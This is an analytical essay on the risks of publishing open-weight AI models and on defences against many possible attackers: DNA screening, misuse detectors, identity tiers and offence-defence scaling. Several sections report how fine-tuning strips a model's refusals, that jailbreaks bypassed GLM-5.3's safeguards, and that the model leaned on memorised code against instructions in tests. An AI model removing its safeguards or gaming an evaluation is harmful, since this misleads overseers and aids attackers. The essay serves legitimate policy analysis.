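The buffer has probably already begun for models that can help novices create known pathogens. Toner thought so because OpenAI had described its models as "on the cusp" of giving such help. OpenAI's o3 later matched a top team of virologists on a written test. By April 2026, the open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 152 on Epoch AI's index of general ability, against 147 for o3, though the margins of error overlap. A general score can't show whether Kimi K2.6 knows as much virology, but it gives little reason to assume that only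 closed models have that knowledge. Of the biological measures on Toner's list, checks on orders for custom DNA could start soonest, because companies can do most of the checking with software they already have.

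## Releasing model weights to everyone

When a developer publishes a model's weights, the delay before its capabilities reach the public ends that day. One company usually makes this decision alone. Few people object to the many small or old models that the public already downloads, so the dispute is mostly about new models near the frontier in dangerous skills such as hacking and virology.

### The case for restriction

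The first argument for keeping such models closed is that nobody can undo a release. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) write in *Beyond the Binary* that open-weight models have "no undo button", because anyone can copy the file and pass it on indefinitely. A developer that wrongly keeps a model closed can still publish it later, so waiting has some value whenever the developer might still learn something about the danger. But in the meantime, everyone who would have put the model to good use has to go without it.

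Users can also remove the safeguards. A model's training to refuse is stored in the same weights as its abilities, and anyone who has the weights can change them. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, cite research in which a small amount of further training undid a model's refusals. This can happen by accident when people train a model on harmless data. The gap between what a model does with its safeguards and what it can do without them also grows with model size, so a large model's behaviour at release is a poor guide to what others will get it to do. Licences are a weak substitute for safeguards. Özcan and colleagues mention that Meta's licence prohibited military use, but its models allegedly ended up in Chinese military work.

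One skilled group can remove a model's safeguards for everyone. Altering the largest models requires expensive hardware and expertise, which most criminals lack, but a group that succeeds can publish the altered copy for others to run without knowing how it was made. Each attacker has to complete most steps of an attack separately, but removing the safeguards needs to succeed only once anywhere in the world, and after that its difficulty no longer protects people.

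Finally, releasing weights gives everyone access at the same time, so a ransomware gang can get the model on the same day as the firms that defend against it. The developer of a closed model can give hospitals and security firms access before the public, and can ban a customer who misbehaves. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that no single task holds cybercrime back, and that criminals could gain a great deal from AI that helps with many tasks and runs on machines nobody else can monitor.

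People disagree about how much harm follows from releasing model weights and whether it outweighs the benefits, but hardly anyone disputes that releases are permanent or that people can remove safeguards.

### The case for release

Supporters of open weights say that defenders need them too. A security team can run an open-weight model on its own machines, adapt it to its own network, and use it to examine files that the team is not allowed to send to another company. In 2026, Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, investigated a break-in that involved OpenAI's models. According to Axios, safeguards prevented the leading American models from helping, so Hugging Face used Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2. A victim examining an attack asks many of the same questions as an attacker, and a defender who has only closed models depends on another company's filter to tell them apart.

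Z.ai says its GLM models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious or critical, including some in the core of the Linux operating system. It argues that a world with open attack surfaces must also have "an open shield".

Releasing weights also helps researchers, because some studies of how models work internally are impossible without them. Outsiders can check a developer's claims much more thoroughly when they have the model. A hospital can run the model on its own premises and keep patient records there, and a clinic without reliable internet can still use it. People can also adapt the model to languages that large companies neglect.

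Another argument for release is that restriction concentrates power. If a handful of companies control all the best models, they decide who may use them, for what and at what price, and a government can press them to cut somebody off. Many supporters consider this as serious a danger as misuse. The two are hard to compare because we can roughly estimate the harm from misuse as N·p·s·D but have no similar formula for the harm of depending on three or four firms. Risk assessments therefore tend to leave out the harm of dependence, which makes restriction look better than it should.

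Supporters also say that if one developer holds back, another will publish. An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, calls the effort to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". It recommends that governments prepare for a world in which anyone can run a model like Anthropic's Mythos on a desktop computer. That is sensible, because open-weight models are only four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking.

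Withholding weights can still help, because it delays the capability until the next comparable release. How much it helps depends on when that release would come. A five-month delay would double a five-month adaptation buffer, while a two-week delay would hardly matter. Every developer can also truthfully say that a rival is about to publish, but if they all publish for that reason, their own releases are what make the claim true.

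### Measuring what a release adds

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argued that the relevant risk is marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what existing tools already make possible. At the time, some studies had reported that a chatbot could give dangerous information but had not checked whether a search engine gave it too.

The method proposed by Kapoor and colleagues has six steps. An analyst names a specific threat, describes the risk that exists without open models, and describes the existing defences. The analyst then looks for evidence of how much risk open models add, assesses how easily society could defend against that added risk, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues found that most earlier studies of misuse had skipped some of these steps. In their worked examples, they judged the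 marginal risk low for automated discovery of software flaws, partly because defenders could use the same tools, and considerable for fake sexual images of real people. The judgement about images has held up well, but the one about software applied to the models of early 2024, which could do very little of what GLM-5.3 can do.

OpenAI used a similar test before it published its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Its researchers trained the larger model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, as an attacker might. The retrained model did worse than OpenAI's closed o3. It may have been slightly better at biology than existing open-weight models, but it did not advance much beyond them. This was a better test than measuring the model with its refusals intact, because people who downloaded the weights could train the model to stop refusing.

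The main weakness of marginal risk is that each release raises the baseline for the next. Suppose a regulator allows any model that raises yearly losses from computer crime by less than 10 per cent over what existing tools would cause, and each new model raises them by 8 per cent. Every model passes, yet losses more than double after ten releases and are nearly five times as high after twenty. Tse and colleagues accept this objection and advise developers to review the cumulative trend periodically.

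One solution is to fix the baseline at a certain date, as Anthropic does when it compares new models with the best AI of 2023. But this can rule out releasing a model that adds nothing to what people can already download, even though withholding it would not remove the others. A developer deciding whether to publish one model should therefore compare it with what is available today, but a government should use a fixed date when deciding how much risk to accept from all releases together and how fast defences have to improve.

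Analysts must also decide which alternatives to compare a release with. Tse and colleagues would compare an open-weight release with closed models as well as existing tools. A closed model is a poor alternative for a criminal if it refuses harmful requests and its provider keeps records and bans users, even if the model scores higher on tests. The comparison should therefore count only what a criminal could get from the closed model, which depends on how well its safeguards work.

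### The least cautious developer decides

Several companies can now train models near the frontier, and only one of them has to publish its weights for everyone to have access to such a model. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call the general problem the unilateralist's curse. Their 2016 paper of that name describes a group of well-meaning people, each of whom can take an action that affects everyone. Each person estimates, with some error, whether the action would do more good than harm. If anyone who thinks it worthwhile can go ahead, the result depends on the most optimistic estimate.

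Suppose that releasing a model's weights would do more harm than good, and that each of n developers has a probability e of wrongly concluding the opposite. If their errors are independent, the probability that at least one of them releases the weights is 1 − (1 − e)^n.

| Developers able to publish | Chance of release if each errs 5% of the time | Chance of release if each errs 20% of the time |
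|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 20% |
| 5 | 23% | 67% |
| 10 | 40% | 89% |
| 20 | 64% | 99% |

A developer that knows about the unilateralist's curse should be less willing to release a model's weights than its own estimate suggests. If nine competitors have examined similar models and decided to wait, the tenth should consider whether it has noticed something they missed or has simply made the largest mistake. Bostrom and his co-authors suggest that developers in this position defer to the group, for example by following the majority. Requiring unanimous agreement would create the opposite problem, because the most pessimistic developer could then keep useful models closed.

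The table probably overstates the effect of honest mistakes. Developers read the same research and run many of the same tests, so their errors are not independent. But they also have different incentives. A company with few paying customers may win users and reputation by giving a model away, while the market leader would lose sales. Özcan and colleagues note that one company can publish, with hardly any evaluation, a model that another would consider too dangerous to open. Better estimates would not solve this problem, because the companies would still have different incentives.

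### GLM-5.3

Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is the best test so far of both sides' arguments. Z.ai announced the model on 14 August 2026 but let only selected security partners use it, in controlled environments, while it spent two weeks testing and strengthening the safeguards. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), citing the model's documentation, reports that the model's hacking skills developed faster than expected. Z.ai had deliberately trained the model on hacking tasks, as Axios reported, so only the size of the improvement can have been a surprise.

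Baptista and Chen report for Reuters that the protections Z.ai said it had added included systems to screen risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Screening and monitoring apply when people use the model through a service that runs them. Someone who downloads the weights can run the model without either, leaving only the training.

Z.ai presented the launch as a challenge to Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos, and argued that small security teams and volunteer programmers should have such tools too. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that three days later Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, responded by warning about open-weight models whose hacking skills are close to the best. The weights appeared on Hugging Face on 28 August. KIberblick puts the minimum requirement at 217 gigabytes, far more than the graphics card in a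 gaming PC can hold.

The release gave people a much more capable model to download. ExploitBench tests how far a model can get towards turning 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. In July, UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint evaluation by the British and American government institutes, reported scores of 24 per cent for GLM-5.2 and 32 per cent for Moonshot's Kimi K3. Z.ai reported 54 per cent for GLM-5.3, still behind the leading closed models. On CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, Z.ai reported 84.5 for GLM-5.3, slightly ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These scores suggest that GLM-5.3 was about as good as those two models at finding flaws but worse at exploiting them.

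Outside testers mostly confirmed that GLM-5.3 was a large advance. On 17 September, CAISI described it as the most capable open-weight model at hacking, according to Fasano and colleagues. The security company Irregular tested it on 13 simulated attacks with many dependent steps. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model completed three at least once, which was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model.

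Irregular also asked the model to find flaws that researchers had planted in open-source programs. In roughly 80 per cent of the successful attempts that the researchers examined, the model had used memorised parts of the original code. In a separate test, it repeatedly reproduced memorised code even though they had told it not to. A model that has memorised the correct version of a program can spot a planted change without identifying why it is dangerous, so these tests may overstate how well GLM-5.3 would find unknown flaws in software it has never seen.

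### How weak the safeguards were

Fasano and colleagues, who work for Anthropic, found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time in simulated tests. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in showing that its approach is safer. Its staff also know Claude's defences well, and the comparison would be more convincing if outsiders had chosen the attacks.

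Other evidence supports this. GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's 13 attack scenarios. This result is slightly ambiguous because Z.ai meant the model to allow authorised security testing, and an attack on a simulated network is a test. But a criminal can also claim to be running an authorised test. In July, CAISI (2026) had found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed help with developing attacks and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models' safeguards did, though GLM-5.2 was potentially harder to trick than other Chinese open-weight models. Kimi K3's safeguards also failed to stop it from attempting attacks in the joint British and American evaluation.

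These results matter less for skilled attackers than they seem to, because, as CAISI points out, such attackers can get around even robust safeguards on a model they run themselves. Stronger refusals would mainly have hindered people who use the model through a host or won't make the effort to find an altered version. There are probably many such people, so better safeguards would have been worth having, but they would not have answered the main objection to the release.

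### What happened after the release

About a month after the weights appeared, Lambert, who writes about open models, argued that critics had been wrong about the danger. He wrote that GLM-5.3 had crossed the threshold that made Mythos Preview so alarming in April, yet there was little public evidence that much had changed. He suggested that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos in April. He thought computer crime would have increased faster, but along its existing trend.

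Lambert was right that some people had made strong predictions. He quotes the podcast host Rob Wiblin, who said in April that Mythos would be "an actual disaster" in the hands of criminals or hostile states. Nothing that happened in September matched that description.

A month without a major attack is much weaker evidence against a moderate increase than against a large one. If AI-assisted attacks large enough to make international news happened four times a year on average, and the release doubled that rate, the chance of seeing none in a given month would fall from 72 to 51 per cent. A month without one would therefore do little to show whether the rate had doubled, but it would be strong evidence against a prediction of one such attack a week.

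The argument about April has another problem. If Mythos had leaked in April, attackers would have had it before the defenders in Project Glasswing had fixed anything. GLM-5.3, a somewhat weaker model, reached attackers almost five months later. September was calm after defenders had a head start, which is what Anthropic hoped its restricted release would achieve. The calm therefore doesn't show that the restriction was unnecessary.

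A wave of disclosures followed in late October, including PHP2Shell and flaws in GitLab, a service that programmers use to store and manage code. On 29 October, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals after hackers were suspected of stealing billions. Lambert warned against reading too much into it, since cryptocurrency businesses have a long history of losing money to hackers.

A disclosure means that somebody found a flaw and reported it, which is often good news. The October wave of disclosures doesn't show which models people used to find the flaws. Closed models were also finding many flaws by then, so the wave might have come even if Z.ai had not released GLM-5.3.

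On 30 October, Lambert said that he still largely stood by what he had written, but was nervous about it and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word. He now expected companies to be forced into expensive changes in how they build and maintain software, and gave more credit to those who had predicted a period of instability. He still thought that finding a flaw was only one of several steps towards doing harm. In Epoch AI's experiment with Firefox, for example, an attacker would also have had to get people to visit a malicious website, although getting people to click on a link is one of the oldest and easiest parts of computer crime.

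### Attacks traced to open-weight models

The PaperCut campaign has the clearest link to a developer of open-weight models. It began three days after the release of GLM-5.3, but GreyNoise identified the model used as one from DeepSeek. Even this link doesn't prove that the campaign depended on published weights, because DeepSeek also sells access to its models through its own service, and the operator might have been able to use that.

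In August, researchers at the security company Dream found that an automated attack on Taiwan's government had used "open-source AI agents", according to Axios. The description does not identify the model, and "open-source" may refer only to the agent program, which can run on a closed model. No investigator appears to have publicly traced an attack to GLM-5.3.

Known cases probably undercount the misuse of open-weight models. OpenAI and Anthropic can search their own records for signs of crime, and both publish reports on what they find. Nobody holds similar records for a model that runs on an attacker's own computer. The PaperCut operator left working files exposed, but a more careful attacker would leave less evidence, so the small number of traced attacks is weak evidence of how many there have been.

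### Altered models on Hugging Face

People can get models whose safeguards somebody else has already removed, and they do not have to search obscure forums to find them. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Hugging Face carried more than 6,500 models whose labels indicated that somebody had removed their safeguards. The site took down one that its maker had marketed for cyberattacks, but many of the others were still there in November. George Kurtz, the head of CrowdStrike, which sells protection against such attacks, called these models "certainly problematic".

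The number of altered models is, on its own, a poor measure of danger. Hugging Face had more than 200,000 text-generating models in mid-2025, so the altered ones were at most about 3 per cent of the total. Many are probably versions of the same few originals, or too small to be much use to a hacker. People also have innocent reasons for wanting a model that doesn't refuse, such as writing violent fiction or testing their own network. Still, thousands of altered models were on a public, searchable website, which confirms that when one group removes a model's safeguards, everyone else can use the result.

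Hugging Face could make these models harder for casual users to find by removing more of them, but it could not recall copies that people had already downloaded. Tse and colleagues also cite a study that found that restrictions on use often disappear when people upload altered versions of a model.

### The November 2026 framework

In November 2026, Tse and colleagues published a framework for managing the risks of open-weight models. It was a joint work by Z.ai and Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation. They call the risks of openness irreversible and say that available safeguards typically fail against people who alter the weights. This is notable because Z.ai is itself a leading developer of open-weight models.

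The framework sorts models into green, yellow and red zones. Developers may publish a green model's weights in full if the remaining risk is acceptable even after someone removes the safeguards. Yellow models need a restricted or gradual release, such as access for approved researchers or through a hosted service. Developers should suspend the release of red models. To choose the zone, they consider where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do after hostile modification, and how well society can absorb the harm.

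The list is reasonable, but the framework relies on an overall judgement and gives no numbers specific to open-weight models. Two developers could follow it honestly and reach opposite decisions, so the unilateralist's curse remains. The framework also cites the GLM-5.3 release as an example of staged access, but doesn't state which zone the model belonged to. That detail would have shown readers more about how the scheme works in a hard case than the rest of the example does.

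### Staged release

In a staged release, the developer gives access to a few users first and widens it gradually. OpenAI did this with GPT-2 in 2019, when it published larger and larger versions over nine months and said it had found no strong evidence of misuse. But GPT-2 could barely write a coherent page, so its release is weak evidence of how the method would work with a dangerous model.

Staged release helps against hacking if defenders use their early access to find and repair flaws before attackers get the same tool. Z.ai's two weeks gave its partners enough time to find flaws, but hardly enough for software makers to fix them and for customers to install the fixes. Project Glasswing gave defenders months, and they still had a great deal to do. How long early access should last depends on the state of the software. A developer could wait until its partners were finding serious flaws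 at a clearly lower rate and most users of the affected programs had installed the repairs, but no developer seems to have tied a release to such a measure.

How early users access the model during a staged release also matters. Meta's Llama could leak because approved researchers received the weights. Z.ai's partners worked in controlled settings, which is safer, but in both cases everyone eventually got the full model. A staged release delays full public access and can reveal a problem early enough to cancel the public release, but it does not make the published weights less dangerous.

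### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Developers can also remove hazardous material from the training data, so that a user who disables the model's refusals still cannot get knowledge it never acquired. The best-known test is *Deep Ignorance* (2025), in which O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on data from which they had filtered text related to biological weapons. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on such text, more than ten times as much as earlier methods. Filtering did not reduce their performance on unrelated tasks.

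This is the strongest evidence for any safeguard that survives release, but it comes from models far smaller than GLM-5.3. The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the question or through a search tool. Filtering therefore works best for facts that are hard to find, and does less against an attacker who already has the documents and wants help understanding them. Tse and colleagues add that researchers do not yet know which training material produces which abilities, so a developer may remove the wrong material.

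Filtering training data looks much less promising against hacking. A programmer who can find and repair a flaw understands most of what an attacker needs to know, so a model trained without that knowledge would be a worse programming tool, and developers sell their models largely on coding ability. Developers could still decline to give a model extra practice in attacks. This would sacrifice less than filtering, but Z.ai chose not to take this precaution.

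Other methods are meant to remove knowledge from a finished model or make the model harder to retrain. Researchers have repeatedly broken these defences. In some cases the knowledge was only hidden, and a little training on unrelated material brought it back. A newer approach would confine dangerous abilities to a separate part of the model, which the developer withholds when it publishes the rest. So far researchers have shown this only on a small scale.

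### A lower threshold for open models

It makes sense to consider an open-weight model dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one if it has fewer working safeguards. If a closed model's safeguards stop 95 per cent of harmful uses and an open-weight model's stop none, the closed model could be 20 times as dangerous without its safeguards as the open one and still cause the same expected harm. If the closed model's safeguards stopped only half of harmful uses, it could be only twice as dangerous. The case for treating open models more strictly therefore depends on how well the safeguards on closed models work, and developers of closed models should have to demonstrate this before they ask for stricter rules for their rivals.

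Tse and colleagues support lower thresholds and would test a model after modifying it as an attacker might, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. They would also let a threshold rise as society becomes better protected. If every company that makes custom DNA screened its orders, for example, it might be reasonable to publish a model that would have been too dangerous before.

There is little direct evidence for this approach. The experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 survey expected a large benefit from combining closed, well-protected models with DNA screening, but they judged the two measures together, so the result doesn't show how much keeping models closed would achieve alone. A threshold also works only if it binds every developer that could cross it, and no such common threshold exists. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is better at hacking than GLM-5.3, in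 the same month that the framework appeared.

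## Defence against many possible attackers

Governments have long defended against a few known enemies by threatening to punish attacks, tracing them to those responsible, inspecting sites where enemies could build weapons, and controlling the supply of materials. These methods all become less effective as possible attackers multiply or hide, though for different reasons.

### Punishment, tracing, inspection and supply

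A threat of punishment deters an attacker if q·F is greater than G, where q is the chance of getting caught, F is the severity of the punishment and G is what the attacker hopes to gain. For a state that fires a nuclear missile, q is close to 1 and F may be its own destruction. For a criminal, q depends partly on how many other criminals there are. If the police can solve 500 computer crimes a year, for example, q is 1 in 2 when criminals commit 1,000 and 1 in 200 when they commit 100,000. A lower q tempts more people to commit crimes, which lowers q further.

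In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang rely on deterrence only between states. They expect rival powers to hold back from a bid for AI dominance because the others could sabotage their data centres. But they recommend limiting the capabilities of terrorists and small rogue states, whose behaviour is harder to predict.

Punishment also depends on attribution, which means identifying the attacker. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, so investigators of a nuclear explosion would start with a short list of suspects. After a computer attack, the list may include anyone with an internet connection. The PaperCut operator left working files on an open server, yet nobody has publicly named a suspect. An attacker can also pose as somebody else. Chan worries that a private group could attack the United States or China and make the other country look responsible,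 and proposes a hotline so the two governments can check before retaliating.

Inspection works when there are few sites to visit and they are hard to hide. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes applying it to AI by putting tamper-evident cameras in data centres and using satellite images to find undeclared sites. That could work for the huge sites where companies train frontier models, but inspectors could not visit every office with a server or every home with a gaming PC.

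Hendrycks and his co-authors also propose that governments control the supply of AI chips much as they control enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence that names the buyer, owners would report resales, and officials would verify that old chips were scrapped. A chip could also estimate its own location from signal delays, to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, and shut down if it was in the wrong country. These controls could stop a rogue state from assembling the many thousands of chips needed to train a frontier model. They would do far less against people who download a finished model, since in Puri's simulations a single old chip could have run much of a fraud campaign.

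### A billion users and ten thousand offenders

A company that runs a closed model can look for malicious users among its customers, but very few of them are malicious. Suppose a service has a billion users and one in 100,000 is malicious. A detector that catches 99 per cent of the malicious users and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the rest would catch 9,900 malicious users and wrongly flag about a million others.

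| | Malicious users | Harmless users |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 10,000 | 999,990,000 |
| Flagged | 9,900 | 999,990 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 998,990,010 |

The detector flags 9,900 offenders and about a million harmless users, so roughly 99 per cent of the people it flags are harmless. Although the detector is very accurate, harmless users outnumber malicious ones so heavily that even a tiny error rate makes most alarms false.

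A company could afford to check a million people once, since at ten minutes each the work would take about a hundred employees a year. The greater harm would come from banning harmless users, or reporting them to the police, without checking. If the detector judged messages instead of people, a billion users who each sent ten messages a day would produce about ten million false alarms every day.

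How much the 100 missed offenders matter depends on how much harm each could do. A bank would be very satisfied if only 1 per cent of fraudsters got past its detector, but if each of the 100 could start a pandemic, the detector would have failed.

### Second checks and identity

If a second detector with the same error rates checked only the flagged users, it would flag 9,801 offenders and about 1,000 harmless people, so more than nine in ten of those flagged twice would be malicious. This assumes that the two detectors make unrelated mistakes, which is optimistic, because a harmless question about a dangerous virus is likely to trigger both. If the second detector repeated a tenth of the first one's false alarms, it would flag about 100,000 harmless users along with the 9,801 offenders.

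Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, suggest judging users by their behaviour across many outputs. Suppose a company has a billion harmless users and 10,000 malicious ones. Each request from a harmless user has a 0.1 per cent chance of setting off an alarm, and each request from a malicious user has a 10 per cent chance. If the company acts only against users who set off at least five alarms in 100 requests, it catches about 9,760 of the malicious users and only about 70 of the harmless ones.

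Those figures again assume that the alarms are independent. But a virologist asks about viruses every day and could set off more alarms than a terrorist. An offender could also spread the requests over many accounts so no account reaches five.

Identity checks, which banks call know-your-customer checks, help with both problems. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes using them to decide who gets access to dangerous capabilities. New anonymous accounts would have the full safeguards, while a virologist with a verified need could use the model more freely. Bans would also be more effective, because a banned user would need a new identity as well as a new email address. Anthropic already has tiers of this kind in Fable and Mythos. Once most honest virologists have verified access, the company can be stricter with everyone else while hindering research less.

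Verification shows who somebody is and where they work, but little about what they intend. If the FBI was right about the anthrax letters, the sender was a government specialist who would have passed almost any check. A company therefore still has to monitor its trusted users. It also has to decide what to do about competent people whom no well-known institution can vouch for.

### Models on private hardware

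Detectors, bans and access tiers all require a company between the user and the model, so they don't work against someone who runs an open-weight model on their own machine. If half of the 10,000 offenders switched to downloaded models, the detector would catch at most 4,950 people. The million false alarms would remain, so only about one flagged user in 200 would be malicious. The offenders who switched would probably be the more careful ones, and better screening gives others a reason to switch too. Chan describes a similar problem, "safety arbitrage", in which malicious groups look for the least restrictive AI system in the United States or China. Common safety rules for companies in both countries would reduce this problem, but could not apply to models that people had already downloaded.

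### What a restriction costs everyone else

Nearly every attempt to prevent misuse also prevents some legitimate use. Anderljung and Hazell call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff and propose judging a restriction by multiplying two ratios:

(total harm from misuse ÷ total value of legitimate use) × (share of the harm prevented ÷ share of the value lost)

The product of the Value Ratio and the Targetedness Ratio is the harm a restriction prevents divided by the legitimate value it destroys. Leaving aside the cost of running it, the restriction is worthwhile if this product is greater than 1.

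If the company in the screening example blocks everyone the detector flags, it prevents 99 per cent of the harm and loses 0.1 per cent of the value, so the Targetedness Ratio is 990. Because there is only one malicious user for every 100,000 others, the product exceeds 1 only if the average malicious user does at least 101 times as much harm as the average harmless user gets in value. If the service is worth $200 a year to a harmless user, malicious users would have to do about $20,000 of harm a year on average, counting those whose plans come to nothing. A professional fraudster with hundreds of AI agents might well exceed that figure, but most people who ask a chatbot for a fake parking permit would not.

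Anderljung and Hazell generally prefer to act later, when an attacker uses the output or after the harm is done, because by then there is more evidence of what the person is doing. A persuasive email may be phishing or ordinary marketing, and the text alone often doesn't show which. OpenAI's early tool for detecting AI-written text caught only 26 per cent of it and wrongly flagged 9 per cent of human writing, so it was far less targeted than the detector in the example. Spam filters work at a later stage and do much better. Researchers at Microsoft and Google estimated that people would see 300 times as much spam if companies didn't invest in stopping it.

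Restricting the capability itself is easier to justify when later defences are weak, the possible harm is very large, or honest users would hardly notice the restriction. Anderljung and Hazell give the example of drug-discovery software. In 2021 two researchers showed that such a program could generate more than 40,000 toxic molecules in a few hours on an old laptop. Anderljung and Hazell would offer these programs only through a service that keeps records, with special approval for people who study antidotes. They think that controls on ingredients and on companies that make chemicals to order probably matter even more.

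### DNA, payments and hosting

A chokepoint outside the model works whether the attacker got advice from a closed model, a downloaded one or a textbook. A company that makes DNA to order, for example, can compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is.

Screening DNA orders is among the most widely supported measures against biological attacks. However, The Counterfactual, a newsletter, reported in a piece on a 2026 American bill that no country legally required DNA companies to do it. The United States had come closest in 2024, when it made screening a condition of federal research funding. In May 2025 an executive order paused the screening framework and gave the White House science office 90 days to revise it. More than a year later, according to Legis1 (2026), the Congressional Research Service could not determine whether the office had done so. It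 also found no single federal law enforcing biosecurity beyond the Federal Select Agent Program, which controls who may hold certain dangerous microbes and toxins.

The 2024 framework had gaps even as written. *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025), from the advocacy group ARI, urged Congress to extend screening to buyers without federal funding. It also called for clearer legal authority over benchtop synthesisers, which let a laboratory make its own DNA instead of ordering it from a company.

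The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, which Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced on 29 January, would order the Commerce Department to write binding rules. Companies would have to screen orders, verify customers, help detect orders split between suppliers, and submit to audits, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the bill. Fines could reach $750,000. The Senate referred the bill to a committee. A competing bill, described in the House Science Committee's *The Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act*, would support voluntary standards instead.

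The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security welcomed the Senate bill in *Commends Senators' New Bill to Create Federal Biotech Security Framework* (2026) and said that many leading American firms already apply such standards. That makes a law easier to adopt, but the law is still needed. If nine in ten suppliers screen their orders, an attacker will look for the tenth, so protection depends on the least careful supplier the attacker can find.

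Payments have stronger rules. Anderljung and Hazell cite the Fair Credit Billing Act, which lets American cardholders dispute unauthorised charges above $50. Financial companies therefore bear most of the loss and have good reason to invest in detecting fraud. But the rule does not cover people who are tricked into sending the money themselves, as victims of investment scams usually are. Since October 2024, Britain has required banks to refund most victims of such bank transfers, up to £85,000, and to split the cost between the sending and receiving banks. This gives the receiving bank a reason to look for money mules among its own customers. Neither country's rule helps much once the money has been converted into cryptocurrency.

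Hosting companies could provide some of the monitoring that is lost when a developer publishes a model's weights. Anderljung and Hazell point out that big cloud companies probably already check customers to comply with American trade restrictions. Those checks look for people and organisations on a government list, so they are of little use against unknown attackers. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers. Even a strict version of that rule would miss Americans, hosts outside American jurisdiction, and attackers who use stolen accounts or their own machines.

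### When both sides invest more

The offence-defence balance is how easy it is to attack successfully compared with defending, for a given technology and level of investment. AI gives both attackers and defenders more capability for their money. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) asked which side gains when both invest more, and concluded that the answer often changes as investment grows.

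For example, a wall along half of a country's border does little good, because an attacker can go round it. A wall along the whole border is far more than twice as useful. If the attacker doubles its spending while the defender extends the wall from half the border to all of it, the defender may still end up better off.

In their model of software, a program has N undiscovered flaws. The attacker finds A of them at random, and the defender finds and repairs D. Each flaw that the attacker finds is still usable if the defender missed it, which has a probability of (N − D)/N. The attacker can therefore expect to have

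A × (N − D)/N

usable flaws. The table applies this to a program with 100 flaws when both sides find the same number. The last column changes one of Garfinkel and Dafoe's assumptions, so that defenders repair only half of the flaws they find.

| Flaws found by each side | Usable flaws if defenders repair all they find | Usable flaws if they repair half |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9.5 |
| 25 | 19 | 22 |
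| 50 | 25 | 37.5 |
| 75 | 19 | 47 |
| 100 | 0 | 50 |

When defenders repair every flaw they find, greater investment by both sides helps attackers until each side is finding half the flaws. After that it helps defenders, because fewer flaws remain that only attackers know about. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern OD-scaling, for offensive-then-defensive. But when defenders repair only half of the flaws they find, more investment by both sides helps attackers at every level. The same AI could therefore make a frequently updated web browser safer and an old hospital network more dangerous.

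The model also assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated and that nobody adds new flaws. If attackers and defenders use similar AI models, they will tend to find the same flaws, which helps the defenders. New code can add flaws for attackers to exploit. Ten attackers who each find a random 10 per cent of the flaws will find about 65 per cent between them, although repairing a flaw once stops all ten from using it.

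Most software still seems to be some way from the stage at which defenders win. Neither Project Glasswing nor the wave of disclosures in October 2026 gave any sign that serious flaws were running out. If defenders had found nearly all of them, further searches would find fewer and fewer.

### Why pathogens may follow a different pattern

Garfinkel and Dafoe leave attacks with pathogens to later research, but their explanation of OD-scaling suggests that defenders eventually win if they can block each kind of attack and have the resources to block nearly all of them. A program has a finite number of flaws, even if that number is large. There are vastly more possible pathogens, and a vaccine usually works against only one or a few, so defenders who prepare for each pathogen separately may never cover enough of them.

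Missile defence may be a closer comparison. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's analysis, each interceptor has some chance of missing, and it may be impossible to fire enough of them to stop every missile. If a fifth of the missiles get through, doubling both the missiles and the interceptors doubles the number that get through. Similarly, if DNA screening missed a fixed share of dangerous orders, ten times as many dangerous orders would mean ten times as many getting through, and one may be enough to start an outbreak if the disease is contagious.

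Defenders have a better chance if they protect against routes of infection, since there are only a few. Cleaner indoor air and good masks greatly reduce the number of separate threats defenders have to guard against, which is a strong reason to spend money on them.

### Keeping the capability rare or preparing for its spread

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think governments should keep the most dangerous AI capabilities from rogue actors. They want governments to control chips and developers to protect unreleased weights from terrorists and disloyal employees, but consider it unrealistic to stop the most capable states from stealing the weights. They want countries to agree never to publish the weights of a model as good at virology as an expert. They would also make developers partly liable by default if somebody used their model to cause very serious harm, so that companies have a reason to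 keep improving safeguards without waiting for new rules.

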